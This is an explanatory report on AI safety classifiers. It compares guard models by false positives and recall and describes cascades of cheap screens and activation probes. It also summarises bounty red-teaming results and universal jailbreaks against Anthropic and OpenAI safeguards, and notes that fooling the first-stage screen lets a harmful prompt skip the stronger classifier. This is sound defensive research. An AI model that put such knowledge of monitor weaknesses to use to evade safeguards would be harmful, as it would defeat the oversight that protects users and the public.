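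The larger Llama Guard's recall varied much more, from 7.5% on computer code to 69.8% on cybersecurity. Its low average partly reflects real failures on subjects that its training may not have covered well. A provider dealing with those subjects would have reason to avoid it, but not to replace it with a model that performs at about chance level.

The same researchers found that the 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had a higher average F1 than the 5-billion one, 0.774 to 0.749, and concluded that scale alone doesn't guarantee better moderation. In the company-policy results described earlier, the smaller model generally caught more harmful items but also flagged more harmless ones. That tradeoff can raise F1 when half the test items are harmful.

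Smaller models can also rank higher in comparisons between model families, for reasons that have little to do with size. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, the largest model in its comparison, did substantially worse than several smaller ones. Those models differ from ShieldGemma in training data and design as well as size, so the result doesn't show that a smaller ShieldGemma would do better.

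Within a model family, size may have so little effect that other choices decide the ranking. *UniGuard* (2026) applied one training method to Qwen3Guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on kinds of input that weren't in their training data. The larger models were only marginally better, and the 8-billion-parameter model didn't consistently beat the 4-billion one. With differences that small, a change of template or threshold could easily put any of the three first.

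False positives don't always rise or fall steadily with model size. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5 models to grade answers. The models accepted empty answers as correct least often at 0.5 billion parameters. The rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

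## Can better training do the work of size?

With the right training data, a classifier can flag about a third as many harmless prompts at the same size and roughly the same recall. In one of Anthropic's tests, a small fine-tuned classifier flagged fewer harmless prompts and missed fewer harmful ones than a larger model. Other apparent improvements mostly shifted the threshold, so the classifier blocked fewer harmless prompts but missed more harmful ones. Size still matters, since recall rose with size in the five-size experiment, which kept the training the same.

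### Llama Guard from one version to the next

Meta's first three Llama Guard models have 7, 8 and 8 billion parameters, so size explains very little of any difference between them. Meta built the later versions on newer Llama models and trained them differently. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested these three and six other guard models on 12 public datasets. Each cell below gives the share of harmless items flagged, then the share of harmful items missed.

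| Test set | Llama Guard (7B) | Llama Guard 2 (8B) | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, prompts | 15.2%, 17.0% | 7.6%, 12.5% | 2.8%, 18.0% |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 1.4%, 53.0% | 3.1%, 62.7% | 5.0%, 50.0% |
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 2.4%, 60.9% | 3.6%, 43.6% | 4.4%, 34.9% |
| HarmBench, answers | 12.9%, 47.0% | 19.3%, 21.5% | 35.3%, 3.7% |

On XSTest, the second version flagged 19 of the 250 safe questions, down from 38 for the first version, and missed 25 of the 200 unsafe ones, down from 34. The third version flagged only 7 safe questions but missed 36 unsafe ones. A higher threshold for flagging could produce that change by itself.

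The trend was the opposite on ToxicChat, whose prompts come from real chatbot users. The third version flagged about 125 of the 2,491 harmless prompts and the first only about 35, although both missed about half of the toxic ones. Thresholds don't explain this, because the first version also had the highest AUPRC, which averages over all thresholds. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUPRC on ToxicChat of 0.700 for the first version, 0.437 for the second and 0.482 for the third. On OpenAI's moderation set, however, the AUPRC rose from 0.845 for the first version to 0.887 for the third. ToxicChat's broad definition of toxicity may be closer to the first version's definition of harm.

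Liu and colleagues also gave each model the single word "unsafe" as a prompt. The first Llama Guard assigned it an 18% probability of being safe, the second 84% and the third 53%. A model that reacts less to single words should do better on XSTest, which is full of alarming words, but may gain little on ordinary prompts.

The 35.3% for HarmBench is high, but it may matter less to users because the answers in that set respond to harmful requests, so many of the harmless ones are probably refusals. A user who asked for something harmful loses little if the system blocks a refusal. Llama Guard 3's scores also depended partly on the prompt. When Liu and colleagues left the answer blank, the model gave it an average 63% probability of being safe after a harmless prompt, but only 16% after a harmful one.

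These models are now old. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than Llama Guard 3 in the Qwen team's tests, and it also did worse on XSTest in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026). The published precision and recall imply that Llama Guard 4 flagged 17 safe questions and missed 45 unsafe ones, compared with 8 and 40 for Llama Guard 3. Chance could account for some of the gap, but there is no sign that the newer, larger model is better.

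### Better calibration doesn't mean fewer false positives

The main subject of the study by Liu and colleagues was calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches the share of its verdicts that are correct. If a model is 95% confident in each of 100 verdicts and only 80 are correct, its confidence is 15 points too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into bands by confidence and averages these gaps:

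ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in band m, out of N. For prompts, Llama Guard's average ECE fell from 28.5% in the first version to 22.9% in the second and 16.1% in the third. For answers, it stayed between 22% and 24%. On WildGuardMix prompts, most verdicts from the first and third versions had confidence above 90%, far higher than their accuracy justified.

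A developer can correct overconfidence without changing a single decision. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the difference between the model's raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" by a constant, T:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_unsafe − z_safe) / T))

If T is above 1, every probability moves closer to one half, but none crosses it. The model therefore flags the same prompts at a threshold of one half. The prompts also stay in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change.

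Another method, contextual calibration, does change decisions. It divides each probability by the one the model gives for a blank prompt. Llama Guard 2 gives a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, so after the correction it flags any prompt whose original probability of being unsafe was above 1.1%, instead of 50%. This is equivalent to using a much lower threshold on the same ROC curve. Contextual calibration reduced the model's average ECE on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0%, but a provider that adopted it to improve calibration could block many more harmless prompts.

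### Teaching a classifier what is harmless

Anthropic's 2025 experiments are better controlled than the Llama Guard comparison because Sharma and colleagues varied specific parts of the training and measured the effect of each.

One experiment removed the synthetic harmless examples, which came from the written list of permitted topics, from the training data. The classifiers still trained on the contractors' pool of harmless prompts and answers. Sharma and colleagues report that including the synthetic examples improved robustness by over 40%, but they do not make clear whether this means per cent or percentage points.

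Harmless training examples help a classifier catch attacks, probably because a classifier trained on too few of them gives high scores to some harmless prompts. To stay within the limit on false positives, the researchers then have to raise the threshold above those scores, which lets more attacks through. With better harmless examples, the threshold can stay lower. A provider could instead use the same improvement to block fewer harmless prompts.

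The researchers then divided the permitted list into three groups: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, such as fraud. Removing any group made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, so examples outside chemistry helped as well as near misses such as school chemistry. No group was the most important for both classifiers. In preliminary work, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding topics that a classifier blocked too often, adding them to the permitted list and retraining.

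The model's earlier training also affected how well the classifier worked. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, presumably all the same size. One had only the initial training on text, one also had Anthropic's usual training to be helpful and harmless, and one had further training to be helpful even with harmful requests. The first made the best classifiers. The researchers suggest that the other two had already learned definitions of harm that conflicted with the new rules. For example, a model may have learned to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while these rules cover only chemical weapons.

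Recall at fixed false-positive limits also rose substantially when the researchers fine-tuned Haiku on larger shares of the training set. Using more kinds of transformation, such as translation and paraphrase, generally helped too, though that experiment used only a quarter of the training data. As with the results on model size, the paper gives these results only as charts.

### A trained Haiku against a prompted Sonnet

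The clearest case of training outweighing size is a comparison between the finished Haiku classifiers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that was not fine-tuned as a classifier. Sharma and colleagues tested Sonnet with instructions alone, with written reasoning before the verdict, and with 32 worked examples from the training data.

The Haiku classifiers blocked the most jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals on Claude.ai traffic and cost the least to run. Because they did better on both kinds of error, a difference in thresholds can't explain the result.

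In a separate test, the researchers gave Sonnet increasing numbers of examples that it had got wrong with instructions alone. Recall at fixed false-positive limits generally rose, but Sonnet still didn't match the smaller trained classifier. Each example makes the prompt longer, so this method soon becomes impractical.

Only the smaller model was trained for the task, so this comparison favours training over size. A fine-tuned Sonnet might well have beaten the fine-tuned Haiku. But for a provider choosing between prompting a large model and fine-tuning a small one, the result clearly supports fine-tuning.

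### Small models taught by larger ones

A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method known as distillation. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, as the teacher and a DeBERTa model with 435 million as the student. The student learned from both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities:

loss = (1 − λ) · KL(teacher, student) + λ · BCE(label, student)

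KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, BCE is binary cross-entropy, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than plain labels because they can show that a prompt is borderline, for example with a probability of 0.6.

Existing datasets contain too narrow a range of harmful requests, so a student trained on them alone does poorly on new ones. Lee and colleagues therefore had a language model write 100,000 more requests. Two other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each request, and the teacher labelled the results. The table gives the AUPRC on four test sets.

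| Model | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (8B) | 0.887 | 0.482 | 0.900 | 0.813 |
| Student (435M), existing data only | 0.787 | 0.684 | 0.881 | 0.834 |
| Student (435M), with the new requests | 0.879 | 0.755 | 0.884 | 0.827 |

With the new requests, the student averaged 0.836, compared with 0.772 for the teacher, while using less than a quarter of the compute. But that lead depends on ToxicChat, where the teacher, Llama Guard 3, does unusually badly. Averaged over the other three sets, the two models are practically equal, and the student had trained on part of one of those sets, WildGuardMix. It is safer to conclude that the student matched its teacher, which is still impressive for a model about one-eighteenth the size.

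The AUPRC scores suggest that, for the same number of correct flags, the student would wrongly flag far fewer prompts than its teacher on ToxicChat and slightly more on OpenAI's set. They don't show whether the student would match its teacher at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Lee and colleagues also reported F1 scores, which understate the benefit of the new requests. On OpenAI's set, the requests raised the student's AUPRC from 0.787 to 0.879, but its F1 only from 0.709 to 0.724. The student had become much better at ranking prompts by harmfulness, but its classifications at the default threshold improved only slightly.

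Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, deal more directly with false positives. They argue that existing data has too few examples that are sensitive but safe, so classifiers learn shortcuts. Their method trains a generator against the classifier. The generator rewrites labelled prompts, often in another language, and the researchers add only the rewrites that the classifier gets wrong to the training data. They then retrain the classifier from scratch, train the generator to produce more rewrites of that kind, and repeat. In mathematical terms, the classifier minimises, and the generator maximises,

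E[−log p(y | x̃)] − β · KL(generator, reference)

where x̃ is a rewritten prompt, y is its label, and the term with β keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. The method looks for harmless prompts that the classifier flags as well as harmful ones that it passes, so it could reduce both errors.

One weakness is that each rewrite inherits the label of the original prompt. If the generator turns a harmless prompt into a harmful one, the classifier's correct flag counts as a mistake. The generator then learns to make more such rewrites, and the classifier learns to pass them. Deng and colleagues filter the data to limit such problems.

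DuoGuard is a classifier with half a billion parameters. The DuoGuard paper reports that it beat larger guard models by nearly 10% in F1 on English tests and ran 4.5 times as fast.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a more direct way to supply harmless examples that are hard to classify. To reduce false positives, its developers had 74 open language models write pairs of similar prompts or answers, one risky and one harmless.

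### Guard models that reason before deciding

A guard model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which takes more computation but no more parameters. GuardReasoner works this way. According to *MrGuard* (2025), GuardReasoner's developers trained it first on examples with written reasoning and then on difficult cases.

The F1 scores that Islam and colleagues collected suggest that reasoning before giving a verdict adds little when the test data resembles the training data. On WildGuardMix, GuardReasoner scored 87.5% with 1 billion parameters and 89.0% with 8 billion. WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters and gives its verdict without reasoning, scored 88.9%. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.8%. GuardReasoner and WildGuard both trained on data from the same collection as the test, which probably explains most of their lead over Llama Guard 3.

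Islam and colleagues started from ARBITER, a reasoning model. For each prompt, it writes a short text making the best case that the prompt is harmless, another making the best case that it is harmful, and a third weighing the two. This suits questions like those in XSTest, where an alarming phrase has an innocent meaning. But ARBITER took about 9.4 seconds to judge a single prompt on one Nvidia H100 chip. A provider that waited for the verdict before answering would make every user wait that long.

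LR-GUARD, the new model, replaces the written texts with 32 learned tokens: eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and 16 for weighing them. It processes them in a single pass. During training, the researchers pushed its internal states at these tokens towards the states ARBITER had while writing the matching texts. They also trained a second component to reconstruct the texts from LR-GUARD's states, so that people can inspect its decisions. LR-GUARD reached its verdict in 70 milliseconds, or 505 if it also listed the phrases that made a prompt unsafe.

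On XSTest, LR-GUARD flagged 4.0% of safe questions and caught 95.5% of unsafe ones, while ARBITER flagged 4.8% and caught 97.0%. LR-GUARD therefore had two fewer false positives and three more misses. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks with some harmless look-alikes, LR-GUARD caught slightly more jailbreaks than ARBITER (96.7% versus 96.15%) but also flagged more harmless prompts (9.05% versus about 7.7%, judging from ARBITER's precision). LR-GUARD's precision there was still 99%, because about nine-tenths of the prompts were jailbreaks. Overall, LR-GUARD is about as accurate as ARBITER and more than 100 times as fast.

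Like Llama Guard 3, LR-GUARD has 8 billion parameters and started from Llama 3.1. On XSTest, it missed 9 unsafe questions instead of 40 and flagged only two more safe ones than Llama Guard 3 did. Size can't explain that gain. Some of it may come from reasoning, but Islam and colleagues also used different training data.

Training LR-GUARD separately on three datasets shows how much the data matters. Each cell in the table gives the false-positive rate, then recall.

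| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 16.5%, 90.3% | 17.9%, 87.9% | 4.4%, 86.2% |
| WildGuardMix | 40.1%, 94.1% | 6.1%, 86.6% | 5.3%, 90.6% |
| ToxicChat | 12.4%, 72.2% | 6.6%, 62.6% | 1.4%, 85.4% |

On the ToxicChat test, the model trained on ToxicChat flagged less than a third as many harmless prompts as the one trained on AEGIS2.0, with nearly the same recall. Training on WildGuardMix gave a similar advantage on the WildGuardMix test. The ToxicChat model also had a low false-positive rate on the WildGuardMix test, but this is much less useful because the model missed more than a third of the harmful prompts there.

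These figures come from one training run for each dataset. They also show the benefit of training on data from the same source as the test, labelled to the same standard. A provider rarely has labelled examples that match its own traffic so closely, but the results suggest that collecting some could help more than moving to a larger model.

### Better classifiers and moved thresholds

Most of these changes affected the two error rates by different amounts, often in opposite directions. To separate real improvements from shifts in the threshold, we again assume that scores follow bell curves and set each new model's threshold to match the old model's recall. The last column estimates how many harmless prompts the new model would then flag.

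| Change | Test set | Harmless flagged by the old model | Harmless flagged by the new model at equal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard to Llama Guard 2 | XSTest | 15.2% | about 5% |
| Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 3 | XSTest | 7.6% | about 5% |
| Llama Guard to Llama Guard 3 | ToxicChat | 1.4% | about 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4 | XSTest | 3.2% | about 8% |
| LR-GUARD, from AEGIS2.0 to WildGuardMix data | WildGuardMix | 17.9% | about 7% |
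| LR-GUARD, from AEGIS2.0 to ToxicChat data | ToxicChat | 4.4% | about 1.5% |
| ARBITER to LR-GUARD | XSTest | 4.8% | about 6% |
| ARBITER to LR-GUARD | WildJailbreak | about 7.7% | about 8% |

The XSTest estimates depend on a handful of flagged questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. The step from Llama Guard to Llama Guard 2 and the two changes of training data stand out as real improvements. From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 3, the false-positive rate on XSTest fell by five points. About three of those points seem to come from better separation, and the rest from a stricter threshold. The small differences between ARBITER and LR-GUARD seem to come from moved thresholds or chance.

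Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic varied the harmless examples, data volume and transformations used in training, and compared recall at fixed false-positive limits, so the gains can't come from a moved threshold. For DuoGuard and GuardReasoner, F1 alone doesn't show whether the gains come from a better classifier or a moved threshold.

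## Can a cheap screen in front of a larger classifier keep its accuracy?

Putting a low-compute screen in front of a larger classifier can cut the compute used for classification by more than 90% without losing accuracy on fixed collections of attacks. On Anthropic's live traffic, though, the screen didn't noticeably reduce refusals, and the system that used the least compute refused slightly more conversations than the one before it. Paid attackers found too few weaknesses to show whether a screen makes a system easier to beat.

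### Why the screen can afford mistakes

In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which determines whether to block them. A mistaken flag from the first classifier uses some extra compute but doesn't block anyone by itself. The provider can therefore set a much lower threshold for flagging than if every flag blocked a user.

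Even a mediocre classifier can be a good screen if its threshold is low. Suppose its scores follow the bell curves used earlier, with centres 3.6 standard deviations apart. Lowering the threshold so that the classifier flags 10% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1% raises the share of attacks it catches from about 70% to about 99%.

In the simplest cascade, the system blocks a conversation only if both classifiers flag it. The screen can only remove flags, so the cascade's false-positive rate and recall can't exceed the second classifier's. If the screen catches 99% of a set of attacks and the second classifier catches 95%, together they catch between 94% and 95%, depending on how many attacks both miss.

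The loss is only guaranteed to be small for the attacks in the set. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic post, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker can get the weaker model to classify a prompt as safe, the stronger model will never check it.

The average cost of checking a conversation is

cost = c₁ + e · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second classifiers on it, and e is the share of conversations that the screen escalates.

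In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a two-stage cascade of the two exchange classifiers compared earlier. The smaller one, which costs about a third as much to run, screened traffic for the one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set the screen's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, and it escalated about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The screen accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the researchers report.

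A cascade therefore greatly reduces the extra compute needed for a larger second classifier. Doubling c₂ would raise total compute by only about 23%, compared with 100% without a screen. The screen accounts for most of the cascade's compute, and halving c₁ would save about 38% of the total.

The published compute saving is larger than the formula predicts because the researchers also updated the second classifier. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than their earlier exchange classifier, but the updated second classifier alone used 3 times less. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself, compared with 2.3 from the formula. The formula's inputs are approximate, which may explain the gap.

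### A linear probe as the screen

To make the screen cheaper, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe. As the guarded model reads and writes, each of its layers produces activations, the lists of numbers from which it works out the next token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ contains the activations at token t, and w and b are learned. The score zₜ is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so a score of 0 means even odds.

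The probe reads activations that the guarded model already computes, so it adds very little work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers reduced this risk during training by averaging the score over the latest 16 tokens. If one harmless token scores 12 and the other 15 each score −4, the average is −3, which is still well on the harmless side. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so it has to store only one number.

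The second change deals with the shared-opening problem described earlier, in which training penalises a low score on the harmless start of a harmful answer. The researchers weighted the penalty at each token by how harmful the probe thought the text was:

loss = Σₜ vₜ · BCE(y, pₜ), with vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged score, pₜ is the corresponding probability, y is the label and BCE is binary cross-entropy. The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1.

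Suppose an answer turns harmful only in its last quarter, and the probe gives its four quarters average scores of −4, −4, −4 and 3. With equal weights, the penalty is about 3.0, almost all of it from the first three quarters, which the probe correctly scored as harmless. The new weighting puts 99.7% of the weight on the last quarter, and the penalty falls to about 0.06. If the whole answer is harmless and the last score is a false alarm, the new weighting raises the penalty from about 0.8 to about 3.0. The probe can therefore give low scores until harm appears without a large penalty, but a single confident false alarm is penalized heavily.

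Each change improved the probe on the fixed set of exchanges from paid attackers, and using both worked best. Reading fewer layers made the probe worse, as did averaging over many more or many fewer than 16 tokens. Training it on more than about a quarter of the data didn't improve it further.

### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

On the same attacks, the probe beat the smaller separate classifier and nearly matched the one built on Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged harmless science questions more often. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's worked substantially better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers, which takes more compute.

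The likely reason is that the probe makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how each pair of classifiers ranked the attackers' exchanges, and found that the probe's rankings matched Haiku's less closely than the two separate classifiers' rankings matched each other. All were trained on the same kind of data, but the separate classifiers processed the text from scratch, while the probe used the internal states of the model that wrote it. To write a disguised answer, the guarded model has to represent the answer's real meaning, and some of that meaning may be visible in its activations.

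The benefit of averaging depends on how far the errors differ. Suppose two equally good classifiers each separate harmless and harmful scores by d standard deviations, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average separates the scores by

d · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

With d at 3.6, each classifier catches about 70% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Averaging their scores catches the same share at a false-positive rate of about 0.07% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, or about 0.013% if the correlation is 0.5. Adding a classifier that takes little compute but makes different mistakes can therefore reduce false positives more than adding a second classifier much like the first.

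That calculation assumes that the errors are as independent on harmless conversations as on attackers' exchanges. The researchers measured the agreement only on attackers' exchanges, so it is uncertain how much averaging reduces false positives in ordinary use.

In their final system, the probe screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

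final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

A probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 combine to −0.15, so a low score from the second classifier can offset a high probe score. But a very high probe score can make the system block a conversation that Haiku alone would have passed, so the simple cascade's guarantee about false positives no longer applies.

The probe uses almost no compute, so the formula reduces to roughly e · c₂. The probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, which implies about 18 times less compute than running Haiku 4.5 on everything. The researchers report a 100-fold saving on their fixed dataset, with better protection than Haiku alone, but a saving that large requires escalating only about 1% of exchanges.

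Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation when it guards Claude Opus 4. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage for a model that uses less computation.

### How large a classifier can a probe replace?

The earlier work by Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. They used the Claude 3 Sonnet family, as in the five-size experiment, and trained every detector to recognise requests for information about biological weapons. The training data contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful.

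The metric was the area under the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale. This scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%, unlike an ordinary AUROC.

| Detector | Assumed cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activations of the whole prompt | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
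| Probe on every token, with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Guarded model with only its last layer retrained | 4.25% | About equal to a separate classifier costing 25% |

Anthropic kept the real architecture confidential, so the compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative. The first probe did badly because a short harmful passage has little effect on the average over a long prompt. The second uses the highest value of a moving average, so it can still detect such a passage.

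The result for the retrained layer suggests that the size of the underlying model still matters. On prompts like those in its training data, this detector's loss was as high as that of much smaller models. On unfamiliar attacks, it matched the largest of the separate classifiers below full size, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to the larger model underneath. Retraining more layers, up to half of the model, brought no clear improvement. The detector needed the text representation that the guarded model had already computed, but very little extra training.

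Probes let a provider use a large model's capability without running a second large model, so they don't show that a small model is enough. A probe on a small guarded model would probably do worse, since Wu and Wei found that probe errors fall as the model grows.

As screens for a full-sized classifier, both the moving-average probe and the retrained layer cut compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy. Which one works better depends on the compute budget. If the screen and classifier together may use 5% of the compute the full-sized classifier would use alone, the probe takes 0.1 points of that and can escalate 4.9% of harmless prompts. The retrained layer takes 4.25 points and can escalate 0.75%. With larger budgets, the retrained layer was generally the better screen.

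Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the full-sized classifier alone. The researchers think this happened because the two detectors made different mistakes, so the screen removed a much larger share of the second classifier's false positives than of its correct flags. Suppose a screen removes half of the false positives and 1% of the correct flags. The provider can then lower the second classifier's threshold until false positives return to their old level, and may catch more attacks as a result.

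Nobody had attacked these detectors directly, and they read only prompts. The smaller classifiers may also have done worse than they could have, because their base models were trained on less data, in proportion to their size. Anthropic later argued that attackers find a model's internal states much harder to manipulate than its output, but the 2025 post cautions that probes might hold up worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked.

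### What four systems refused and missed

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had people attack four complete systems. They counted a serious weakness when one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The table's 95% Poisson intervals, calculated from the published counts, show how much a count of rare, independent events can vary by chance.

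| System | Relative compute | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts (95% interval) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design, with input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0.036% |
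| Probe, then probe and Haiku 4.5 together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0.050% |

Most of the fall from the original 0.38% came with the rebuilt 2025 design, and the largest later drop came with the exchange classifier.

That drop could come from added context, a larger model or both. For the exchange system, the researchers removed the smaller model that processed only answers and had a Haiku-based classifier process the prompt and then the answer. The classifier evaluating the answer was therefore larger and also had access to the question. Testing a small exchange classifier, or a Haiku classifier that processed only answers, would have helped separate the two effects.

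The two-stage cascade refused almost the same share of traffic as the single exchange classifier. Replacing its screen with a probe, and adding the probe's score to the final decision, cut computation by a further factor of eight, but refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.05% of traffic. Part of the rise may come from differences in traffic, because the two cascades guarded different Claude models. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system ran on real conversations to measure how it would perform. In one version of their abstract, Cunningham and colleagues give the two-stage cascade's 0.036% as the refusal rate of their "production-grade" system, which may confuse readers who compare it with the later 0.05%.

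The attack results are less certain than the refusal rates. Any rate between 10.0 and 20.5 weaknesses per million attempts fits all four intervals, so the four systems could be equally robust. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, and comparing the counts directly better shows how strong the evidence is.

If the final system and the rebuilt 2025 design were equally robust, the final system would still lead by at least this much by chance about 15% of the time. Its lead over the two-stage cascade would arise by chance about half the time. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. A gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence that the newer systems are harder to beat, but there is almost none that the probe is the reason.

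These calculations treat attempts as independent, but one attacker may submit thousands of variations on the same idea. For the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with marking guides, and raised the rewards for universal attacks while reducing them for less universal ones. The guides may have helped attackers find weaknesses, and the new rewards may have led them to spend time on harder goals.

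The live attacks also don't show whether the screen weakened protection. The two-stage cascade and the single exchange classifier had almost identical discovery rates, but the cascade also had a newer second classifier. Any improvement in that classifier could have offset a loss from the screen. A direct test would need paid attackers to work against Haiku 4.5 alone.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers from the two-stage cascade. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system's bounty programme either, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but the two-stage cascade's results show that one could still exist.

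### Escalating uncertain cases or whole topics

A screen can escalate intermediate scores instead of the highest ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system that uses a probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system used the language model in 8% of cases. It had a lower error than the probe or a language model alone, on a measure that gave the most weight to false positives, though the error bars were wide. However, the system doesn't send very high scores to the language model, so it would block any harmless conversation that the probe scored that high.

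*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also escalates the cases a probe is least certain about to a language model. The task was to recognise high-stakes conversations, which need not be harmful. At various compute budgets, the cascade did better than the probe or the language model alone, even when the language model was a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that performed worse than the probe. This is further evidence that a second classifier can help by making different mistakes, even when it is weaker overall. The cascade came close to the best performance of the strongest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, with a fraction of the compute.

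*SafeRoute* (2025) trains a separate router to recognise prompts that need a larger model, rather than relying on a score from the small one. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 handles the easy prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter guard model handles the hard ones. The router balanced speed and F1 better than other ways of choosing between the models, including on four of six datasets when the larger model was Granite Guardian. But in Young's test, the smaller Llama Guard flagged 13 times as many harmless prompts as the larger version. If the router leaves such prompts with the small model, that model's false positives become final, and F1 alone doesn't measure how often this happens.

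*ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's system card for a version of ChatGPT that can act on a user's behalf, describes a two-stage cascade. A fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology, and if it does, a reasoning model decides whether the content gives dangerous assistance. The system checks users' messages, the tools' external calls and the final answers.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
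| Topic classifier | Separate biology from everything else | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous assistance from other biology, on deliberately hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Most of the topic classifier's mistakes do little harm. About a quarter of the items it escalates have nothing to do with biology, but the reasoning monitor can still let them through. The share of traffic it escalates is about 1.3 times the share that concerns biology (recall divided by precision). If 5% of traffic were about biology, the monitor would check about 6.5% of all traffic, close to the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalated.

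Recognising a question's subject is simpler than detecting harm, because the screen doesn't need to distinguish a student's question from an attacker's. An attacker has to hide the subject to get past it. But every recognised biology question goes to the monitor, so people who work in biology are affected by the monitor's mistakes far more often than other users are.

About 35% of the reasoning monitor's flags were wrong on a test set of borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Because of that selection, the figure doesn't measure how often the monitor blocks ordinary biology questions. OpenAI says it favoured recall over precision and that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

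OpenAI's later *GPT-5* system card reports that the company used the same two models to protect GPT-5 without retesting them. Outside attackers did test the new combination. Reviewers examined 60 examples from successful jailbreak reports against GPT-5 and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. The other two were grading errors. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to details of the monitor's design, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer, and OpenAI was working on a fix. These tests didn't measure how many legitimate questions the cascade blocks.

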